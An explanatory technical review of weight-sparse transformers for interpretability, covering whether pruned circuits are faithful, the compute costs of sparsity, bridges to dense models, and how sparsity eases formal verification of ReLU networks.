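A rate of 15% is still low, since the procedure found no short rule that held up reliably for the other 85% of nonzero weights sampled from the best model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but they include the zero weights, which makes the result look better than it is. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a rule, more than 99% of all weights are "explained", but the zeros contribute nothing to what the model does.

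Some of the failures probably come from the method rather than the weights. The rules can test only nearby tokens, so they cannot express ideas like "this name refers to a person". One weight from the string circuit lowers the chance of a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. Its best score was −0.98 with rules that could test only the current token, and 0.83 with rules that could test tokens up to eight back. The choice of LLM changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger LLMs found rules for more weights. Many weights also have effects too small to measure reliably. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects had robust rules.

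So 15% is closer to a lower bound on the share of weights with a simple description than to an estimate of that share. But a weight can pass this test without being fully understood, because the rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it does. A passing rule may also miss up to a quarter of the weight's average effect, whereas a proof must hold on every input in its set, including those where the rule is false.

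The two methods can be compared on the two neurons of the string circuit. The incoming weights that carry the quotation-mark signals in Gao and colleagues' diagram scored 0.99 and 0.98. Each neuron also has incoming weights that the diagram leaves out. Some of these have clear rules, but one, on the neuron for single quotation marks, scored only 0.34.

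## Whether the extracted circuits match what the model computes

Circuit pruning alters the model it is supposed to explain. It searches for a few nodes that can still produce the right answers when the rest are frozen. The resulting circuit may reach those answers in a different way from the full model. Jacob Drori looked for such differences in his February 2026 replication on simple English stories, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*.

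### A replication with readable circuits

Drori trained one dense model and three weight-sparse ones, which kept between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights. He studied three tasks:

- Choosing a pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- Choosing a pronoun after two names. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun has to match the first name.
- Ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

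The sparse models' circuits were usually smaller than the dense model's, though the result was weaker on the punctuation task. This broadly supports the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found in Python models. The comparison is rough because the dense model had 1.4 million nonzero weights and the sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million.

Drori could also interpret the circuits. In the two-name task, a value channel responds to male names, and its attention head attends mostly to the start of the sentence, so it picks up the first name and not the second. The head's output then raises or lowers the score of "him". Drori then checked whether explanations like this one also hold in the unpruned model.

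### Where the circuits and the model differ

Earlier researchers had found that similar pruning methods could get good results on image tasks from untrained networks with random weights. Drori ran a comparable test by changing the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". This rule would not help a model predict stories, which is what the model was trained on. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, meaning it gave the "correct" word a probability of about 95%.

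The nonsense rule needed 30 nodes, while the real pronoun task needed only about 10 for a similar loss. But 30 nodes is still a tiny part of the network. If pruning can produce a small, accurate circuit for a task the model doesn't do, then producing one for a task it can do is weak evidence of how the model does it.

Drori next compared attention in the full model and the pruned circuit. In the full model, an attention head at the last word of the pronoun prompt attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It still gets the answer because pruning kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole sentence still carries the gender. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, but locating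 it is a large part of what the model does.

Some nodes also changed their meaning:

| Node | Activation in the pruned model | Activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Layer 1, attention output 244 | at the last word, shows the gender of the first name | at the last word, does not depend on the first name |
| Layer 1, MLP output 1455 | negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | at the last word, does not separate questions from statements |

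The change in node 1651 is the least serious, because the node still separates the genders and its values have only shifted. The other two nodes push the answer in the right direction in the pruned model, but they can't do so in the full model because their activations there don't contain the information needed.

Drori's last test checked whether a circuit behaves like the model on slightly different prompts. The two-name prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fit them equally well. One matches the gender of the first name, and the other picks the opposite gender to the second name. They disagree only when both names have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both are men, matching the first name gives "him" and picking the opposite gender to the second gives "her".

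The full model, with 3,072 residual channels, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't be relying on the second name alone. Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability of almost zero on same-gender pairs, as they would if they relied on the second name alone.

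Same-gender prompts in the pruning data would have exposed this error. The full model may contain both rules and combine them, in which case the circuits are real but incomplete. Either way, a researcher who had run the search only once might have published a confident description of the wrong rule. In a less familiar task, researchers would not know which prompts to add.

Sheng and Fu (2026) argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A dense model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero seemed to use largely the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. The overlap between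 groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance.

Some nodes in those circuits were not arbitrary. They appeared only in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules, and removing them from a sparse model reduced accuracy on those proofs but left accuracy on single-rule proofs mostly intact. Even the sparsest of these models kept one weight in ten, a much larger share than in Gao and colleagues' models.

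### How a search finds the wrong circuit

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, proposed one cause in the discussion under Drori's post. If a search can freeze many nodes, it can freeze important ones whose effects cancel.

Suppose the circuit contributes 2 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, node A contributes 5 and node B contributes −5, for a total lead of 2. Removing A alone would reduce the lead to −3, and the model would answer wrongly. Removing both leaves the lead at 2, so the search can discard A and B together, and the circuit seems to explain everything. On another input, the circuit might still contribute 2 and B −5, but A only 1. The full model's lead is then −2, so it answers wrongly, but the circuit predicts that it answers correctly.

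The search has many chances to find such coincidences. Twenty nodes can be on or off in more than a million combinations, and a model has thousands of nodes. The search can also remove nodes that work against the target answer. In the nonsense task, many nodes in the full model presumably help keep the score of "is" low after a comma. Deleting them could leave a few that happen to favour "is" slightly more after male names.

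Other models show signs of both effects. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studied which attention heads a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters uses to label text in several languages. The model kept much of its accuracy when the researchers set every head outside one comparison set to zero (zero ablation). Yet removing that set from the intact model did far less damage than removing the circuit they had found. The researchers conclude that a good score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere.

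*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found the same split in some of its 16 circuits for short story prompts. The circuits had 20 neurons each and gave the target word, on average, 1.01 times the full model's probability. The ratio can exceed 1 because neurons outside a circuit can lower the word's probability. Removing the circuit usually cut that probability to about an eighth. But for a few prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction and removing it left much of the probability in place, because other neurons supported the same word.

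A pruned model can also reach a low loss through normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Drori found that pruning makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation step enlarges whatever remains. Suppose that in the full model the signal for the right answer has a size of 1 and the whole stream has a size of 10, so the normalised signal is 0.1. If pruning shrinks the signal to 0.4 and the stream to 0.5, the normalised signal rises to 0.8. The pruned model is then more confident than the full one, although it has lost more than half of the signal.

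To block this, Drori recorded the number that each normalisation step divided by in the full model, and made the pruned model use the same numbers. The circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. They also did better on same-gender pairs in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024 channels, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference. Drori still thinks freezing the normalisation is right in principle, but it doesn't make the circuits reliable.

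The pruning method of Gao and colleagues has a similar loophole, because it rescales the pruned model's output scores to fit the task. If the correct answer's score is only 0.2 higher than the wrong answer's, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 55%. Multiplying the scores by ten raises that to 88%, which is enough to meet the target loss of 0.15.

### Zero, the mean, and a stricter test

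Gao and colleagues froze nodes at their average over the training text (mean ablation). Drori set them to zero instead, because this gave smaller circuits in nearly all his comparisons. He later regretted the choice, writing that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, though it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A reader replied that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits than zero ablation in their own experiments.

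His four tests are therefore direct evidence only about zero ablation. Mean ablation should make accidents less likely, because it preserves each node's typical contribution. But the mean is taken over all training text, and a node's value on task prompts can be far from it. Freezing the node at that mean still shifts the scores on those prompts, and the shifts from several nodes can cancel.

Whether a circuit works at all can depend on the values used to replace activations. Senthil Kumar found circuits in dense models by replacing activations with their values on an altered prompt. Under mean ablation, two of the circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model scored 0.92.

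Gao and colleagues agree that mean ablation is an imperfect test, and write that safety guarantees based on interpretability need some procedure for checking that explanations are faithful. The standard they measure themselves against is causal scrubbing, from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and its method turns an explanation into a list of swaps that should make no difference:

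1. If the explanation says that a node represents some property of the input, the node can take its activation from any other input with the same property. A channel that represents the type of quotation mark should work equally well with its value from any other double-quoted string.
2. If the explanation says that a node is irrelevant, the node can take its activation from any input, chosen at random.

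The procedure makes these swaps throughout the network at once and measures how much performance remains. It uses values from other inputs rather than a constant, because the network may never produce that constant. For example, if a node is −1 or +1 equally often, its average is 0, and the nodes that take it as input may respond unpredictably to 0. A value from a random input is one that the node does produce, but it carries no information about the current input.

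Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass. The researchers judged the first condition by the experiment that restricted each node to two values, and this restriction worked for some tasks but not all. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They argue that the shortcut does little harm. Freezing a node at an unusual value matters only if the circuit depends on that node, and in that case freezing it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. The errors should therefore make circuits look larger than they are, and seldom make a model look more interpretable than it is. Mean ablation might also remove variation that the model needs. To reduce that risk, they checked that deleting the circuit destroys performance.

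This argument is sound for a circuit that someone proposes before testing it. But pruning searches for the combinations that score best, so it will tend to return the rare cases in which unusual values help. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that a search can find such cases under zero ablation. The deletion check might not catch nodes whose function changes, as it did for two nodes in the table above.

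Explanations have also done poorly on causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Redwood Research applied it to its own explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Different versions of the explanation recovered between 72% and 88% of the performance, and the most detailed one recovered the least. For induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A predicts B after the next A, the simple explanation recovered 35% and a more elaborate one 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that few people adopted the method partly because it "makes your explanations look bad". He thinks the explanations are in fact bad. The group stopped working on interpretability because of these results.

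A false explanation can still pass the test. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which the swaps improve the model's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. The test also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. In Drori's mixed pairs, "the first name is female" and "the second name is male" are true of exactly the same prompts, so swapping a node's value between prompts that share one property also preserves the other. Telling them apart requires testing which words feed into the node or adding same-gender pairs.

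### What the failures leave standing

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says that his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is a promising direction. Some of the evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model running, so a large set of frozen nodes could not jointly produce the right answer. They still found more interpretable weights in Drori's sparse model than in his dense one. The bracket-counting circuit also predicted mistakes that the unpruned model later made.

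The 16-fold average lacks this support because it covers all 20 tasks, and Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand. Drori's results make it uncertain how much of the gap comes from how the models compute and how much comes from how easily the search can exploit them. They don't show that the figure is wrong, because accidental circuits might make the circuits found in both dense and sparse models smaller.

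Other ways of finding circuits may have the same weakness. Attribution graphs trace influence through separate networks trained to imitate parts of a model. Drori expected these graphs to be more faithful because the method that trims them does not directly minimise the loss, but he asked for someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) studied the imitating networks used in such graphs. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these networks matched the model's outputs but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement.

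### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

The researcher who explained the cancelling nodes also suggested a repair. Ordinary pruning turns off everything outside the circuit, so the search has to succeed under only one condition. The alternative is to make the circuit work whichever of the other nodes are on:

1. The pruning algorithm chooses the nodes to keep.
2. An adversary chooses which of the remaining nodes to ablate and which to leave running, using gradient ascent to make the task loss as high as possible.
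3. The algorithm adjusts its choice so that the loss stays low even then.

In the example with A and B, the adversary would ablate A and leave B running. The lead would fall to −3, so the algorithm would have to put A in the circuit and could no longer treat the pair as irrelevant. The nonsense circuit would also fail, because the adversary could leave every other node running. That restores the full model, which does not predict "is" after a man's name. It also returns the stream to its usual size, which removes the advantage from normalisation. The proposer says the method makes freezing the normalisation unnecessary.

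Ablating a random subset each time takes less compute. Random choices would ablate A but not B in a quarter of the trials, so they would also expose that pair, but they could miss a failure that needs a rare combination. The adversary also needs limits, or it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on individual inputs. In the proposer's work, it must make one choice for a whole batch of examples. Redwood Research had suggested a related idea in 2022, in which an adversary adds to an explanation the missing details that would change the result most.

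Even a strong adversary might not detect the rule about the second name. If the full model contains that rule as a separate working route, a circuit made of that route might keep giving the right answers on mixed pairs whichever other parts of the model are active. The adversary tests only the prompts in its batches, and detecting the rule would take different ones.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this repair on a weight-sparse model. Drori proposed a similar but more general programme of finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to optimise it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The circuit for the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes under mean ablation, compared with about 10 under zero ablation. A stricter test could require even more nodes, and the advantage of sparse models would then depend on how much the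 dense models' circuits grew under the same test.

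## What sparsity costs in capability and compute

A weak model can have small circuits because it does less, so circuit size means little without a measure of how well the model predicts. Gao and colleagues therefore score each model on both capability and interpretability. Capability is the model's prediction loss on Python code. Interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its pruned circuits across the 20 tasks. With a geometric mean, halving a circuit of 40 edges counts as much as halving one of 4,000. Lower is better on both scores. The best models form a frontier, along which one score improves only if the other gets worse.

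### What extra width buys

When the total number of weights, zeros included, stays fixed, lowering L0 (the number of nonzero weights) raises the loss and shrinks the circuits, so L0 sets the trade-off between capability and circuit size. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while holding L0 fixed both lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits.

The wider model can do anything the narrower one can, because it can use the same connections and leave the remaining positions at zero. It also has more possible arrangements of connections. If each nonzero weight has 1,000 possible positions, its position carries about 10 bits. Doubling the width gives 4,000 positions and about 12 bits. The circuits shrink because the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons and channels, so each neuron has fewer connections and is less likely to take part in several tasks.

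By this arithmetic, widening the model also seems to bring diminishing returns. Each doubling of width adds the same two bits per nonzero weight but quadruples the number of weight positions that training has to handle. In the sparsest standard models, a neuron has only about two nonzero incoming weights, and doubling the width again with the same number of nonzero weights would leave it with about one.

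Circuit size is only one measure of interpretability. When Gao and colleagues limited every node to two values, models of a given total size generally did better with more nonzero weights. The data were noisy, but this is the opposite of the result for circuit size. Very sparse models may encode more information in the strength of each activation.

Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Barez and colleagues also list training instability and scalability as the method's main limitations. The stated goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. A sparse model might need fewer nonzero weights for the same ability, but the gap is still very large.

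The newest scaling measurements concern activation sparsity instead. *Sparse Transformer* covers 35 small models trained on children's stories, whose weights are dense but whose MLP layers let only K neurons fire at a time. Their loss closely follows

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP neurons per residual channel. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Compared with a dense model the price is higher. The researchers' main sparse model has 32 neurons per channel, while a dense model reached the same loss with four.

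### Where the compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Brain-inspired modular training added 17% to training time in the grid worlds.

Much of the wasted compute goes to multiplying by zero. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, an ordinary matrix multiplication performs 1,000 multiplications for each one that uses a nonzero weight. Skipping the rest is hard on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains these models. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on specialised circuits called Tensor Cores, and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores. Tensor Cores are that fast because they work on tiles, blocks of neighbouring numbers that the chip copies from memory in bulk. Top-k selection scatters the nonzero weights, so nearly every number in a tile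 is zero. Code that fetches only the nonzero weights has to run on the slower general-purpose cores.

The slower cores run at about 6% of the faster cores' speed (60 against 989), so they should finish sooner once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they do so only below 1%, so finding and fetching scattered numbers must take several times as long as multiplying them. If the time keeps falling in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero would run roughly ten times faster on the slower cores than with dense multiplication. That would close only part of the 100- to 1,000-fold gap.

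Gao and colleagues think that no chip can remove this part of the overhead entirely. A chip for sparse models needs wiring that can carry any weight to any multiplier, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic circuits. Current GPUs offer a compromise in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but the speedup is at most a factor of two, and the researchers usually got less.

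Other groups have also made only modest gains from sparse code so far. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU routines for models made sparse with an L1 penalty. With these routines, training ran up to 24% faster, and a 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster.

Training has further costs that running a finished model does not. For each weight matrix, a training step performs three multiplications of about the same size:

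1. The forward pass multiplies the activations by the weights.
2. The backward pass multiplies the error signals by the weights, to send them to the layer below.
3. The gradient calculation multiplies the activations by the error signals.

Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications of about equal size: one for the forward pass, one to pass gradients back to the layer's inputs, and one to compute the gradients of the weights. Sparse weights reduce the work only in the first two, because the third doesn't use the weights. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster. For an MLP input matrix of 2,048 by 8,192, training computes almost 17 million gradient values and then keeps about 17,000 weights. It cannot skip the rest in advance, because the ranking that decides which weights to keep depends on the gradients. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating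 the ranking, or spreading the work of updating it over many steps.

The optimiser's state is also dense, because AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. A standard model with 411 million weight positions therefore needs about 1.2 billion stored numbers for the weights and their averages. Discarding the less important averages made training worse, so the researchers propose trying simpler optimisers that store less, or accepting worse training if it saves enough memory.

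Training also begins with a dense model. On the standard schedule, the share of nonzero weights falls below 1% only after about 49% of training, and sparse routines would be slower than dense ones until then. Because the gradients are also dense, sparse routines could save at most roughly two-thirds of the matrix work in the second half of training, or about a third of the total. Gao and colleagues' largest and sparsest models would save less because they spend 80% of training reducing the number of nonzero weights. Faster schedules reached a similar loss in the researchers' tests, so this may be the easiest extra computation to cut.

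Dead neurons add to the waste. Gao and colleagues hope better ways of restarting them will help, and they also suspect that their training explores possible wirings inefficiently. In *Sparse Transformer*, training restarted inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, yet 22.9% were dead in the widest model with the fewest active neurons, compared with 3.5% in a model half as wide with the same number of active neurons.

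Gao and colleagues think the problems with dense gradients, the optimiser's memory and the dense start are solvable, but they have only proposed fixes. They chose not to rebuild their code around sparse routines because it would have slowed their experiments. The 100-to-1,000 figure therefore reflects both an unoptimised research system and a hardware penalty that they expect to remain. They don't say how much each contributes.

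### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to address the inefficiency of sparse models. One is to find more efficient training methods, and the other is to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. To explain a dense model, they train a weight-sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by AbsTopK, and a linear decoder that maps in the other direction. A bridge is like a sparse autoencoder whose learned units are the residual channels of a working sparse model.

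Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss. At the i-th bridge, dᵢ is the dense residual stream, sᵢ is the sparse one, fᵢ is the encoder and gᵢ is the decoder.

1. The translation term is the sum over all bridges of NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ), where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. It is small when each stream can be translated into the other.
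2. The dense-to-sparse term runs the dense model up to one bridge, encodes its stream, and lets the sparse model finish. It then measures how far the predictions are from the dense model's own.
3. The sparse-to-dense term runs the sparse model up to one bridge, decodes its stream, and lets the dense model finish. It makes the same comparison.

Terms 2 and 3 use the KL divergence to measure the distance between predictions, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They matter because a translation can have a small average error and still lose a detail that the next token depends on.

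Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense layers would predict well. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. The two terms train only the mixtures that switch between the sparse and dense models once, about 16 of them. Low loss on these doesn't guarantee that a mixture that switches more than once will predict well.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering, which means changing an activation and watching the output. They picked a channel from a pruned circuit in the sparse model and recorded its activation on two prompts with opposite answers. They multiplied the difference by the bridge's weights for that channel, corrected for the different scales of the two streams, and added the result to the dense model's activations. A steering strength between 0 and 1 scales the whole change. For example, a channel might be 2 on a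 double-quoted string and −2 on a single-quoted one, a difference of −4. If the bridge's weights from that channel to two channels of the dense model are 0.5 and −0.1, the changes before scaling are −2 and 0.4.

In the first experiment, the channel carried the type of quotation mark into the last attention layer of a four-layer sparse model. The dense model, also with four layers, read a double-quoted string, and its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply as the researchers increased the strength.

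The second experiment used the same dense model with another sparse model. In Python, the line "while True" ends with a colon and "return True" ends with a new line. One channel entering the sparse model's last MLP layer is strongly negative throughout lines that start with "if", "while" or "except", all of which need a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model "return True" and steered it towards the channel's value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first experiment. They interpret this as partly editing the dense model's representation of the line.

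These experiments show that a channel found in a sparse model can point to a direction that controls a dense model's behaviour. They give weaker evidence that both models compute the behaviour in the same way, because the dense model could produce the same signal by a different route and still respond to the edit. Two experiments on one small model are also too few to show how often the method fails. Training the sparse model still takes the full amount of compute, although users can keep running the dense model, which needs less.

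### Buying less: narrow models and mixtures of experts

One way to reduce compute is to train a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, as Gao and colleagues propose. The result would not explain the whole dense model but might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. However, the sparse model could match the dense one on the deception in its training text and miss other kinds, much as Drori's pruned circuits matched a model on mixed pairs of names but failed on same-gender pairs.

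Mixtures of experts save compute in a way that suits GPUs, because the weights they skip come in whole blocks. Gao and colleagues would like to combine them with weight sparsity. They argue that if only some experts run on each token, a model could have more nonzero weights without falling back into superposition. Their experiments do not include such a model. In ordinary mixtures, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense layers, and that the difference grows as fewer experts run per token. Many experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

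These experts still add their outputs into the same residual channels. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each expert its own output channel. Each layer of their model has 768 experts, one per residual channel, and runs 38 of them on each token. Every expert reads all the channels but writes only to its own. They trained this model, a dense model and a standard mixture of experts on 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal computation per token.

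| Model | Loss | Stored weights | Multiplications per token | Channel specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 0.375 |
| Separate output channels | 2.417 | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture | 2.22 | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 0.268 |

Specificity measures how well an LLM's description of a channel fits new examples from that channel and not from others. The standard mixture had the least specific output channels. This does not contradict Herbst and colleagues, who studied the neurons inside the experts. Separate outputs made the channels easier to describe, but kept only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement in loss over the dense model. Some of the difference in loss may come from the standard mixture's larger number of weights and slightly greater compute.

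This design takes much less compute than weight-sparse training, but it makes only the output side of each expert sparse. Each output channel depends on a single expert in each layer, but that expert depends on all 768 inputs.

### Sparsifying a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models and removed connections between token positions. For each pair of positions in each head, they draw a gate that is open with probability

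p = 1/(1 + e^(−q·k))

where q·k is the match score between the query and the key. A closed gate sets that connection to exactly zero. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the prediction loss stays below a target. An automatic multiplier enforces the condition. When the loss is above the target, the multiplier grows and training concentrates on prediction, and when the loss is below it, training goes back to closing gates.

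After fine-tuning for sparsity, GPT-2, with 124 million weights, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, with about 7 billion, kept 0.44%. The target losses were slightly above the original ones, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. OLMo's fine-tuning updated only a small set of added weights, a standard way to reduce the computing resources needed.

The circuits also became simpler. They needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between them, to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the circuit in GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61.

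No weight-sparse transformer comes close to this size with such a small increase in loss, but the two methods remove different things. Draye and colleagues' gates depend on the input text, so a connection closed on one input may be open on another, and the weights remain dense. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with weight sparsity in future work.

### Sparse circuits in dense models

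If dense models already have small circuits, sparse training may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. They tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They estimated each node's effect on the answer, kept the nodes with the largest estimated effects and froze the rest at their average values.

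Earlier studies had looked at the output of each MLP layer, after its neurons' activations have been mixed into the residual channels. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons themselves and found circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost destroyed it. The circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders and required no extra training.

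Neurons also had recognisable roles in a harder task. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The search found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

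The results for connections are less clear. Keeping about 100,000 edges between neurons preserved a little over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Gao and colleagues' circuits average between several hundred and a few thousand edges, though their models and tasks are much simpler and they count edges differently. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results weaken the claim that only specially trained models have neurons worth studying, but don't show that dense models have sparse connections, which weight-sparse training provides.

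Another possibility is that a dense model's wiring would look sparse if researchers removed interference weights, which do nothing useful and exist only because many features share a few residual channels. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The researchers replaced its MLP neurons with learned features that are easier to interpret, then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it can reach. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

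One of the largest virtual weights from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which looks like the completion of a word. In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight only makes predictions worse. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1. A weight's size was a poor guide to whether to delete it, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Gao and colleagues can keep the largest weights because training continues after each cut and the model adapts to it.

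After the 85% cut, about 50 million virtual weights remain, roughly 17 times the number of weights in the original model. A dense model apparently packs many useful connections into few numbers, so a sparse model that gives each connection its own weight needs more of them. If the same holds for larger models, part of the compute gap would remain even on perfect hardware. The researchers suspect that better features would allow more deletions, but they have not yet found a description with fewer weights than the model itself.

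## How sparsity changes the work of a formal verifier

Whether sparse training is worth its compute depends partly on how much easier it makes the network to verify. The best evidence comes from ReLU networks far smaller than any language model, where it is easy to see what slows a verifier down.

### Why cases multiply

On a single input, a ReLU neuron is either active and outputs its total, or inactive and outputs zero. A verifier has to cover a whole region of inputs. A neuron is unstable if its total is positive in one part of the region and negative in another. A stable neuron's total keeps the same sign throughout the region, so the neuron always outputs its total or always outputs zero, and the verifier can handle it with ordinary linear equations.

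Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier must check, so m unstable ReLUs give up to 2ᵐ cases, which is 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore expect a network with 100 unstable ReLUs out of 1,000 to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

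Verifiers skip most of the cases by using branch and bound, which *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes. The verifier first computes bounds on every neuron. If these are too loose to determine whether the property holds, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two branches, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, each with tighter bounds. It can drop a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there, but the search tree can still grow exponentially.

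To compute the bounds, the verifier replaces each unstable neuron with a looser linear description. If the total z lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so the verifier allows any output up to that line. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the verifier allows up to 0.5. *MUC-G4* (2025) notes that this saves time but sacrifices completeness, since the verifier may fail to prove a true property. The error shrinks as the range of z narrows, and is at most 0.05 if z lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

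### What a zero weight saves

Suppose a neuron has a constant of 0.5 and each of its inputs lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If it has three incoming weights of 1, the inputs can move the total by at most 0.3, so the total stays between 0.2 and 0.8 and the neuron is stable. If the same total squared weight is spread evenly over a hundred inputs, each weight is about 0.17 and the inputs can move the total by up to 1.73. The total can then fall anywhere between −1.23 and 2.23, so the neuron is unstable.

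The width of a neuron's range depends on the sum of its absolute weights, so a hundred weights of 0.03 give the same width as three weights of 1. Zero weights therefore make a neuron more stable only if the remaining weights don't grow enough to compensate. They also shorten the solver's equations, whatever the size of the other weights.

Stable neurons also help when two values depend on the same input. Such values can cancel when added, as x and 1 − x did in the contract example, but the verifier misses this if it adds only their ranges. When both neurons are always active, it can add their formulas instead, as Xiao and colleagues do, and get the exact sum.

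### The early direct test

Xiao and colleagues trained small image classifiers with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. For each test image, an exact verifier then tried to prove that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could alter the label. Each row of this table for MNIST adds one step to the row above.

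| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + deleting weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

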